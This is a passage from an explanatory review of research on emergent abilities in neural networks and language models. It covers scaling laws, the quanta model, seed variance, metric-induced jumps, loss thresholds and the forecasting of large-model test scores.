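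To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one before it. They took one head's attention pattern (the proportions in which it draws on earlier tokens) from the later checkpoint and imposed it on the same head in the earlier one, changing nothing else. They tested each head separately this way and picked the 16 with the largest effect. Imposing all 16 patterns together made the earlier checkpoint repeat the string almost as well as the later one. One of these heads attended to the previous token and another to the token that the model had to copy, which are the two steps in an induction circuit.

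The experiment shows that the earlier network already had everything else it needed. Because checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, it can't show that the rest had been ready for long. The team found similar jumps in three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out that Mary rather than John receives something in a sentence about both of them. At a little over 100 million weights, most seeds often lacked the last of these abilities.

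These results are for single examples. Different strings became repeatable at different times in the same run, so a test made of many strings would improve more gradually than any one of its questions. The timing differed even though the model used many of the same heads for different strings. In the 410-million-weight models, the sets of 16 heads for two strings overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for randomly chosen sets. The models were small and the tasks simple, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more complex abilities form in the same way.

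### Why some patterns are hard to find

Nobody can write down the correct attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also designed a task whose correct pattern they knew. The input is a row of 16 random bits, and the output is another row of 16. Each output bit is the parity of the bits at three input positions, which are fixed for the whole run. The network has to solve 16 sparse parities at once, attending to the right three positions for each.

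A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned this task in a series of jumps, one output bit per jump. In the jump that the team examined closely, two heads switched from attending evenly to the whole input to attending to the three bits that mattered. The order and timing of the jumps varied with the seed. When the team added a bias that pushed every head towards the correct positions, the plateaus disappeared and the network learned the whole task almost at once. Nearly all the original training time had gone into finding the right attention pattern rather than learning the arithmetic.

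The difficulty depended on how many input bits there were and how many of them mattered. With 8 bits, the network could learn any version. With 16, it had trouble when about half of them mattered. With 32, it learned almost nothing within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them. These results track the number of ways to choose which bits matter, which is largest when half of them do. There are 70 ways to choose 4 bits from 8, 12,870 to choose 8 from 16, and about 601 million to choose 16 from 32.

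Long inputs caused difficulty even when the pattern was simple. In a second task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Networks learned this task quickly when rows were short, but made no progress in 10,000 steps when rows had 512 cells. The same kind of bias towards the correct cells fixed this too.

More attention heads helped on both tasks, possibly because each head gives the network another chance to find the pattern. MLP-Mixer, an architecture that combines positions using fixed learned weights instead of attention, learned the parity task about ten times faster than the transformer but did worse on the rows of cells. Changing the architecture can thus make one ability appear sooner and another later, and forecasts based on an older architecture would miss both changes.

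### Two clusters of scores

Developers usually train one network of each size and draw a line through the scores. If whether a network learns a task depends on its random seed, the shape of that line is partly due to chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured the effect of chance by training small transformers from hundreds of seeds.

In one experiment, the team trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed a high cluster and a low one. As size increased, the most common score jumped from low to high, while the share of successful runs and the average score mostly rose gradually. By choosing particular random seeds, the team could produce either a smooth curve or a sudden jump from the same training setup.

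The cluster of high-scoring runs appeared abruptly once a network had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. No run succeeded below that size, and most runs failed until the networks were considerably larger. The size at which performance jumps in a single series of runs is therefore a poor estimate of the smallest size that can learn the task.

Suppose, for example, that networks of five increasing sizes have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of learning a task, and that successful runs score 100 and the others 0. The average score then rises in a straight line. But a forecaster who trains one network of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from 0 to 100, and the size at which it occurs varies between sets of runs. In most other cases, the scores go up and down. The three smallest networks all fail 31% of the time, which the forecaster may mistake for good evidence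 that networks of those sizes can't do the task.

For a task that a network either learns or fails to learn, a forecast should give the probability of success. If the next network has a 70% chance of success, a predicted score of 70 matches the average but will be wrong, because the network will score near 0 or near 100. When successes are rare, estimating the probability takes more training runs than anyone does for a frontier model. If 5% of runs succeed, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

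To test language models without that expense, Zhao and colleagues took a finished model with 0.5 billion weights, randomised its last attention layer and its output weights, and trained it further on news text mixed with varying shares of questions from the MMLU exam set. They repeated this 80 times for each share. When exam questions made up 5% of the text, most of the models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, some models scored near zero and the rest scored at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all of them learned the format. A model with 1.5 billion weights learned it every time from the 10% mixture.

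These models differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the right format, which is a modest skill. Models that share most of their weights are also only a substitute for independent runs. But the two clusters remained when the team measured loss on the exam answers instead of accuracy. The split wasn't visible in loss on the general training text, which formed a single, nearly symmetrical cluster, so ordinary variation in how well the models trained can't explain it.

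Larger networks are not always more predictable. Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main one, as English does. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the first rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Three-layer networks mostly got about 70% of such sentences right and did not follow either rule consistently. Most six-layer networks got nearly all of them right, but some got nearly all of them wrong, so the extra layers made the networks more consistent without determining which rule they would learn. In a separate counting task, the chance of success fell over a range of network widths before it rose again.

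### The quanta model

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain how a language model's total loss can fall smoothly even if the model learns many abilities suddenly and at unpredictable times. They suppose that what a model learns comes in discrete pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, and a network either has it or does not. Some quanta help with many predictions and others with very few.

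Number the quanta from the most used to the least used, and suppose that quantum k is the one needed for a fraction

p(k) = k^−(α+1) / Z

of all predictions, where α is a positive constant and Z makes the fractions add up to one. This is a power law like the one for word frequencies in English, where a few words are very common and most are rare. Suppose also that each prediction needs exactly one quantum, and that its average loss is u before the network has learned that quantum and v afterwards. Networks learn the most used quanta first, because those reduce the loss most.

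A network with the first n quanta has a loss of v on the predictions they cover and u on all the others, so its average loss is

L(n) = v + (u − v) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + p(n+3) + …]

For large n, the sum in brackets is close to the area under the curve k^−(α+1)/Z from n onwards, which is n^−α/(αZ). Therefore

L(n) ≈ v + (u − v)/(αZ) × n^−α

The network learns each quantum all at once, but the loss it could still avoid falls as a power law in the number of quanta it has learned.

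With α = 0.5, for example, n^−α is 0.1 for 100 quanta and 0.01 for 10,000. A hundred times as many quanta leave a tenth of the avoidable loss. Z is about 2.612 in this case, which gives the other figures in the table:

| Quanta learned (n) | Predictions that need a quantum not yet learned | How often the n-th quantum is needed | Fall in avoidable loss from one more quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.7% | 1 in 2,600 | 0.5% |
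| 1,000 | 2.4% | 1 in 83,000 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.77% | 1 in 2.6 million | 0.005% |

The last column shows why the loss curve is smooth. Learning one more quantum removes about α/n of the avoidable loss, so once a network has learned thousands of quanta, each drop is too small to see.

Michaud and colleagues turn this into a scaling law for network size by assuming that every quantum takes up the same number of weights. The number of quanta a network can hold is then proportional to its number of weights, N, and the avoidable loss falls as N^−α.

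For data, they assume that a network needs to see some minimum number of examples, τ, before it can learn a quantum. A training set of D examples contains about D × p(k) that need quantum k. The last quantum the network can learn is therefore the one for which D × p(n) = τ. Since p(n) is proportional to n^−(α+1), n grows as (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and putting this into the formula for the loss gives

avoidable loss ∝ D^−α/(α+1)

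With α = 0.5, the exponent for data is one third. Going from 100 quanta to 10,000 takes 100 times as many weights but 1,000 times as much data, because the additional quanta appear less often.

### How well the quanta model fits

Michaud and colleagues first built a dataset to match their assumptions. It contained 500 sparse parity puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law, and each input included a label identifying its puzzle. Networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the total loss fell smoothly. This confirms that the mechanism can work, but leaves open whether language has the same structure.

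The derivation can also be tested against the scaling laws for language models. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, α is the exponent for the number of weights and β is the exponent for data, so the quanta model implies that β = α/(α+1). Their original constants come fairly close, since α = 0.34 predicts β = 0.25 and the published value is 0.28. The corrected constants fit worse, since α = 0.348 predicts β = 0.26 and the fitted value is 0.37. At least one assumption must be wrong for these models, perhaps the equal size of the quanta or the fixed number of examples, both of which Michaud and colleagues chose for simplicity.

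Michaud and colleagues also looked at individual tokens, using Pythia models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion weights. Loss on a few tokens dropped sharply at one model size, as expected if the token depends on a single quantum. On most tokens, it improved at several sizes. They borrow terms from genetics and call the first kind of token monogenic and the second polygenic, meaning that several quanta contribute to the prediction. This interpretation reconciles the gradual improvement with the theory, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because any smooth curve is compatible with the theory if enough quanta contribute to a token. Since each size had only one network, some of the sharp drops could also be due to chance, as the results of Zhao and colleagues would suggest.

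Finally, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tried to find the quanta. It took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped them by gradient, on the theory that predictions that use the same part of a network would change the same weights. Many of the groups made sense. In one, each token was the next number in a sequence, though the numbers themselves differed. The sizes of the groups fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24. The expected slope was −1.08, based on the Pythia models' measured scaling exponent of 0.083. The paper puts the uncertainty in the measured slope at 0.2 or more, so the two are consistent.

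That agreement is weak evidence, however. The exponent of 0.083 describes the whole loss, including the scaling law's floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that fitting a scaling law without a separate term for the floor can make the exponent less than half its proper value. If the proper exponent were near 0.35, as in the corrected Chinchilla formula, the expected slope would be −1.35. The measured slope would fit that slightly better, but the measurement can't distinguish between the two exponents.

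Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They grant that a single smooth process might more simply explain why loss on some tokens falls gradually. They also suspect that some quanta depend on others, in which case frequency alone would not determine the order in which a model learns them.

The experiments on attention patterns give another reason to doubt the fixed order. In the task with 16 output bits, every training example contains all 16, and each depends on the same number of input bits, so they are equally frequent and should be equally hard. Yet the network learned them one after another, in an order that changed with the seed. Longer inputs also made a task far harder without changing its rule. An ability that is common in the training data but hard to find could therefore form later than a rarer, easier one.

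### Other explanations of the smooth curve

Several theories derive a smooth scaling law without assuming that a network learns in jumps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) uses percolation theory, which physicists developed to study how connections spread through a material. The paper treats all possible inputs as points on a grid and links two neighbouring points if the same rule gives the right output for both. If links are rare, the points form many separate clusters. Once the share of links passes a critical value, one cluster covers most of the grid.

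At the critical value, cluster sizes follow a power law. Each cluster then acts like a quantum, with its own rule to learn, and the theory supplies the frequencies that Michaud and colleagues had to assume. For data with many dimensions, the theory gives α = 1. Above the critical value, there is essentially one complicated function to learn, rather than separate skills. A larger network approximates this function more closely everywhere, so loss falls smoothly.

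In Brill's theory, even when clusters are separate, a network uses its capacity wherever that reduces the loss most. It starts with the largest cluster and begins on the next as the first improves, so it refines many rules at once. Abilities would then improve gradually and in parallel, unlike the all-or-nothing quanta of the original model.

The theory predicts a data exponent of 0.5, against about 0.37 in the corrected fit for language models. Brill takes the gap to mean that language models could still learn somewhat more efficiently from data. For network size, the prediction depends on how many weights are needed for one independent adjustment to the function. If each weight counts as one, the predicted exponent is 1, far above the observed 0.35. If the number of adjustments grows only with the width of the network, the prediction is 0.39. Because the theory allows both answers, this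 comparison is so far only a weak test of it. Brill's own experiments matched the predictions well, but they used simulated clusters and a simple method that copies the nearest known example, rather than neural networks. It is also unclear whether language falls above or below the critical value.

Barkeshli and colleagues question whether the data must contain a power law for loss to fall as one. They built a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, and generated sequences by moving from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour. Two-layer transformers learned to predict the next point. The points appeared nearly equally often, and neither the network nor the sequences contained a power law. Loss still fell as a power law in both the number of weights and the amount of data.

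A model can do this task by estimating a table of probabilities, and its estimates improve with every example. Counting how often one point follows another would make the average excess loss fall as 1/D. A power law in the loss is therefore not evidence for discrete skills with power-law frequencies, because gradual learning can produce one too. Language does contain power laws, so the quanta model could still be right about language, but it needs evidence other than the shape of the loss curve.

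Other work starts from measurable properties of text. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) links the power law for word frequencies to the growth of vocabulary in longer texts, then to the growth of the information they contain, and finally to the scaling law. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponent itself from two measurements of a body of text: how fast the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, and how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. Their formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the exponents they measured by training two types of language model on two collections of text.

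This is a better quantitative result than the quanta model has produced for language. It would let a forecaster estimate part of a scaling law before training any models, whereas the older method fits a curve to finished runs. But it predicts the loss, and neither of its two measurements involves a skill.

### Why the curve does not identify the next ability

Even if the quanta model is exactly right, a forecaster could use a perfect forecast of loss to work out how many quanta the next model will have, but not which ones. The formula for L(n) contains only frequencies and losses. If two quanta, such as continuing numbered lists and matching brackets, switched places in the order of learning, and each took on the other's frequency and effect on the loss, the curve would stay the same at every point. The same is true for any other reordering.

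Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often a skill would help to predict the training text. From this frequency, a forecaster could work out the skill's place in the list of skills and so how much data a network should need to learn it. This seems feasible for numbered lists, since a program could count them in the text. The estimate would still need a correction for how hard the skill is for a network to find, and the Pythia results suggest that for models near the threshold the forecast should be a probability rather than a date. It is much less clear how to count the passages that call for planning a proof or deceiving a reader, and a forecaster cannot estimate the frequency of a skill that nobody has thought of.

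## Emergent abilities in large language models and how much of the jump is measurement

Researchers studying grokking or sparse parity can train the same small network hundreds of times and watch an ability form, but those studying the largest language models usually have only the test scores of a few finished models of different sizes. In the early 2020s, some of those scores stayed at chance level as models got larger, then rose sharply. Researchers still disagree about how much of the jump came from a sudden change in the models and how much from the way the tests were scored. If the scoring is responsible, forecasters may be able to anticipate a jump by measuring smaller models differently.

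### The first reports

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites a well-known example from GPT-3. A version with 6 billion weights got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model with 175 billion got 80%. A straight line through the first two scores, with model size on the usual logarithmic scale, would have given a little over 30% for the full model.

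Many other examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by researchers at many institutions. The BIG-bench paper rated each test for "breakthroughness", or how suddenly scores improved with model size. Detecting figures of speech and identifying chemical elements rated high. According to Berti and colleagues, the paper also noted that such leaps could disappear when answers received partial credit, so the argument about measurement dates back to the benchmark itself.

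Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected these cases and gave the effect its name. By their definition, nobody could have predicted an emergent ability by extrapolating from the smaller models that lack it. In practice, they looked for scores that were near chance up to some size and well above chance beyond it. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples in the model's input before the question. Some of their cases were:

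| Test | Models | Largest size near chance | Next size | Increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 1.9 times |
| MMLU exam questions | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 10 times |
| MMLU exam questions | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 39 times |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 8.7 times |

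There was no Gopher model between 7.1 and 280 billion weights, so the two scores are consistent with either a sudden jump or a steady rise across that range.

Results on Word in Context show why Wei and colleagues called the effect unpredictable. The task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one solved example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its designers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM, a Google model, later beat chance without a change to either, apparently because it was larger. Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand and found no clear pattern in which kinds were emergent. The share of emergent tasks was relatively low for arithmetic, the most famous example. Since developers had not chosen any of these tasks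 as training goals, nobody had a full list of what a model could do.

### How small errors multiply

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. Under exact-match scoring, a model gets a mark only if its whole answer is right. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

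probability that the whole answer is right = p^L

For a token with one correct value, p is e^(−loss), where e is the base of natural logarithms, so p rises smoothly as the loss on the answer falls. The exact-match score behaves quite differently. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Loss per token | p | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.693 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.223 | 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
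| 0.105 | 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising the per-token accuracy p from 0.5 to 0.8 corrects an average of three tokens per answer and adds 11 points to the score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 corrects fewer than two more tokens and adds 80 points. If researchers count wrong tokens instead, most of the progress comes before the apparent jump.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with p = 0.5 gets one answer in 1,024 right, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test and appearing to lack the ability altogether.

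Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the errors in a real answer are not independent. When a model adds two numbers, for example, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. When errors cluster in the same answers, more answers are entirely right than p^L implies, and the score rises less steeply. The formula therefore shows how a jump could arise, but whether it describes particular language models has to be tested empirically.

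### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion weights, that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores jumped with model size when answers had four or five digits. The team then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions and replacements needed to correct an answer. By this measure the models improved smoothly with size. When the team used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts.

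"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" relied on published scores for models that weren't available to query. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-bench, at most five showed any sign of emergence. Two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the abilities that Wei had labelled as emergent. Multiple-choice grade gives a mark if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option, so a model can go from no marks to full marks on a question when its probability for that option rises from slightly below a rival's to slightly above it.

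The strength of the 92% figure as evidence depends on how common these two metrics are, because the most common metrics would account for most of the jumps even if the jumps were real. Berti and colleagues also object to the formula behind the count of five metrics. The formula divides the difference between the best and worst scores by a typical step between neighbouring models, and requires a result above 100. For example, a series of models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% gets only 8.5.

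Finally, the team deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly. When they counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the count jumped at a certain network size. Transformers that classified handwritten characters gave a similar result. Their accuracy on single characters rose gradually with size, but the score jumped when a model had to classify several characters in a row correctly. These experiments show that scoring alone can create a jump, but not that it created the ones in language models.

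An early version of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) described the choice of metric as "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The published version describes it as "possibly responsible for some" of them, and Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they don't claim language models can't have emergent abilities.

### When the exact answer matters

Wei defends exact-match scoring in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, arguing that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has little use for an answer that is nearly right. He adds that any rule for giving partial credit would be arbitrary. Berti and colleagues illustrate this problem using the sum 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. If each digit is a token, the answer 2724 has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000.

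Boaz Barak, one of the researchers behind the sparse parity experiments, takes a middle position in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). An athlete in training may jump a little higher every week, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply at some point. Many real tasks resemble the hurdle, especially those with a long chain of reasoning in which one mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time completes the whole chain 36% of the time, and at 99% per step it completes 82%. Schaeffer and colleagues use the same arithmetic, but here the errors compound because of the task itself and would do so under any sensible scoring. A user would notice a large change in what the model can do, even though no single step improved suddenly.

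The smooth curve is still useful if a forecaster can extend it to a larger model and convert the result into an exact-match score before that model exists. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored answers from models that OpenAI had already trained, so their work explains a jump but doesn't forecast one. Wei wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth metrics could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores. Researchers have since built forecasting methods on such metrics, with some success according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). Another difficulty, raised in Barak's essay, is that people may not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until they have solved it.

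There is also evidence that some jumps remain when metrics give partial credit. Wei and colleagues rescored three BIG-bench tasks with every metric the benchmark offered, and the scores still rose sharply at the same model size. Part of this evidence is weak, because some of the metrics don't rise smoothly as answers improve. BLEU, a common score for translations, counts matching sequences of up to four words, so a perfect three-word answer can get zero. The strongest evidence comes from a task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where Wei points out that the loss itself has a large kink.

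### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared test scores with pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them twelve tests at regular intervals during training. Scores improved from the start on eight of the tests, but on the other four they stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then climbed. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam set called C-Eval, and a set of school mathematics problems in each language.

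Models of different sizes followed nearly the same curve of score against loss, so a small model that had trained for longer did about as well as a large one with the same loss. Plotting scores against computing power instead separated the curves for the three sizes on most tests. Results from another 28 small models, trained on different amounts of text, confirmed that loss mattered more than size, although none of these models reached a low enough loss to beat chance on the four harder tests.

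A threshold in the loss also implies a threshold in size. If the amount of text is fixed, loss depends on the number of weights N as

L(N) = e + (c/N)^α

where e is the loss that remains however large the network is, and c and α are constants. An ability that appears when the loss reaches η then appears at size

N = c / (η − e)^(1/α)

In the corrected Chinchilla formula, α = 0.348, so halving the distance between the threshold and the floor makes the required network about seven times as large. An ability whose threshold is close to the floor could therefore require a network far larger than existing models, even though the loss needs to fall only slightly more.

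Du and colleagues checked whether the scoring had created the threshold. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability that a model gave to the correct option stayed flat and then rose at the same loss as accuracy did. They also used the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to remove jumps from another family of models. This score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but this can happen without any gain in knowledge. On questions with four options, a model that always chooses A with complete confidence scores 1.5 on average, and a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 is no evidence of ability, and only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing.

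This is a good reply for multiple-choice exams, but Du and colleagues did not repeat the check on the mathematics problems. They scored those by exact match, so compounding errors may explain some of the threshold there. It is unclear why four different tests should share a threshold. Learning to answer in the right format, which Zhao and colleagues found caused some jumps on MMLU, can't be the whole explanation, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, rose from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the four tests are simply harder.

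Later evidence on loss thresholds is mixed. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports that small transformers of several sizes learned to recall a sequence from their input at about the same loss, though in one comparison the smallest model did so at a slightly higher loss than the others. But Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who gave Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, more training in Basque. One version trained only on Basque text, and the other on a mix that was 20% English. Both became equally good at predicting Basque, but the version with English gained eight points on multiple-choice tests within 2,000 steps, while the other did not make a similar gain. Training without English had quickly destroyed most of the model's ability to learn from examples in its input. Models with the same loss can therefore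 have different abilities if their training text differs. The threshold of 2.2 is also meaningful only for the models of Du and colleagues, because loss depends on the text and on how a model splits it into tokens.

### Scores that fall before they rise

An overall score can also stay flat because a model is getting better at some questions and worse at others. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, examined the results of 56 models on six multiple-choice tests where scores were known to jump. They grouped the questions by difficulty and scored each group by the probability of the correct option. As training compute increased, performance on hard questions fell and then rose in a U shape, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled out until compute passed a certain threshold,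 after which both groups improved and the total score rose sharply.

In one of the hard questions, the model must complete "The second law of thermodynamics tells us that heat doesn't flow from". The smaller models gave an average probability of 18% to the correct option, "cold to hot without external energy", and 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question did not contain "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation does worse on this question than one that guesses. In such a case, a falling score is a sign of partial progress, but a forecaster who extended the trend would predict further decline.

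Wu and Lo's method makes the pattern look somewhat cleaner than it is. They measured difficulty by how badly the models below the threshold did, so the hard group was bound to have low scores there, and we should expect some recovery in other models. They also located the threshold by eye. But their finding fits other reports of U-shaped curves. *Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Practice* (2023) mentions that GPT-4 reversed a decline on Hindsight Neglect, a test that asks whether a bet was wise given the odds, whatever its outcome. Wei considers such reversals strong examples of emergence and doubts that a change of metric would make them smooth. Under Wu and Lo's own continuous score, performance improved smoothly on a Persian question-answering test but still rose sharply on MMLU and arithmetic.

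### Four claims in one word

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "emergent", which can mean that an ability was absent and is now present, that it appeared abruptly, that nobody foresaw it, or that it comes from a new mechanism inside the network. Each claim needs different evidence, and any of the last three can be false even if the others are true.

Whether an ability was ever absent depends on how low a score counts as absence. The larger tests showed that the small GPT-3 models could occasionally add four-digit numbers. But if a capability is something a system can do reliably, any reasonable threshold would separate a score of 1% on three-digit addition from a score of 80%. Strict absence is easier to establish for artificial tasks. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve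 at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. In language models, the size at which an ability appears also varies with how the model is built and trained. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-bench tasks on which PaLM beat chance with 62 billion weights, although GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion did not.

The evidence on abruptness is mixed. GPT-3's progress in arithmetic was gradual when researchers counted wrong tokens, but the phonetic task and the exams in Du's experiments changed sharply even under continuous measures. The two clusters of scores that Zhao and colleagues found across random seeds also remained under a continuous measure. In an experiment cited by Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a critical network size or a critical share of biographies, the networks memorised almost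 none of the biographies, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above the threshold, they began to learn them, and the change was visible in the loss. Gu and colleagues explain this by competition for limited capacity, which prevents a network from learning rare facts until it is large enough. The frequency that a fact needs falls with network size N as 1/N^(α+1), the same form as in the quanta model.

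Sun and Wang found no jumps in a much larger comparison, which used public leaderboard results for 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 models on six harder ones. The fitted curves were wavy but continuous on all twelve. However, the leaderboard combines models built with many different recipes. If each recipe produces a jump at a different size, the combined curve will be smooth, so there could still be abrupt changes within each model family. The result does suggest that a forecaster who knows only a model's size shouldn't expect a universal threshold.

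Whether an ability was unforeseen depends on the forecasters as well as the model. Someone who correctly forecasts p can use p^L to work out when exact-match scores will rise, even if the rise is abrupt, while a gradual change can surprise everyone if nobody thought to test for it. The debate over metrics therefore can't settle whether an ability was unforeseen. The relevant evidence is what people forecast before testing the larger model. GPT-3's designers, for example, failed to foresee that size alone would be enough for Word in Context. According to Wei, OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models with less than a thousandth of its computing power, while other behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half the computing power.

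### Do learned algorithms explain the jumps?

The claim about mechanism is the only one that score curves can't test at all. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, quoted by Berti and colleagues, argue that an ability is emergent only if the network has reorganised itself so that a simpler internal description is enough to predict its behaviour. On this view, a network could reorganise itself while its scores rise smoothly, and a sharp jump could be a result of the scoring method. Berti and colleagues accept this standard and turn it into three checks: whether a circuit appears along with the ability, whether altering the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether someone who understands the circuit can predict the behaviour without the full set of weights. They report that most of the 137 emergent abilities on Wei's list have not been tested this way.

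*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several simpler checks before looking for a circuit, including varying the prompt and removing the solved examples from it. Lu and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023 on 22 tasks and four families of models. According to Berti and colleagues, the models did little better than chance on all but two tasks without examples. Many apparently separate abilities may therefore have depended on one shared ability, in-context learning. These were early models, and later ones do well on many tasks without examples, so the result applies mainly to the jumps of that period.

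Induction heads, a learned algorithm for in-context learning, may be necessary for the few-shot abilities on Wei's list, but they don't explain the size at which each one appeared. They also form in models far smaller than the 13 billion weights at which GPT-3 began to do three-digit arithmetic. The known circuits for addition don't explain the jump either. Researchers found them in models that could already add, and an explanation would also have to identify what the smaller models in the same family lacked. Outside researchers can't make that comparison for GPT-3 because OpenAI has not released the weights.

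The closest case so far concerns abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB, in which the letters stand for arbitrary words. Berti and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in models from three families, with 2 billion to 72 billion weights. Attention heads in early layers convert each word into an abstract symbol that records its place in the pattern. Heads in the middle layers predict the next symbol, and heads in later layers turn it back into a word. Yang and colleagues intervened on these heads to check that they contributed to the answers. Four versions of GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion weights, lacked heads that reliably converted words into symbols, and did poorly on the task.

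A learned algorithm plausibly explains why some of these models have the ability and others lack it. It does not yet explain a jump with size, because GPT-2 is also older than the other models and was trained on different text. Baherwani and colleagues made a more direct comparison by moving attention patterns between neighbouring checkpoints of the same Pythia model, but only for simple tasks in models with up to 410 million weights. Nobody has yet traced any of the documented jumps in large language models' scores to the formation of a particular circuit.

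## Predicting a large model's test scores from smaller models

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding performance as well as its loss. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI fitted a power law to the results of models trained with a thousandth of the computing power, then extrapolated it to predict GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

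OpenAI forecast the mean log pass rate, a less common measure than the average pass rate. A pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and OpenAI averaged the logarithms of these rates over the problems. Suppose a model solves one problem in 90% of its attempts and another in 10%. Its ordinary score, the average pass rate, is 50%, but the average of the logarithms is the logarithm of 30%. A model that solved each problem in 30% of its attempts would have the same mean log pass rate but an ordinary score of 30%. A correct forecast of the mean log pass rate therefore does not determine the ordinary score. The measure is also undefined if a model never solves one of the problems, because zero has no logarithm. Even where the mean log pass rate improved smoothly, larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems.

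Researchers have since tried to forecast ordinary accuracy, on many tests and with much smaller budgets.

### Two steps, through the loss on the answers

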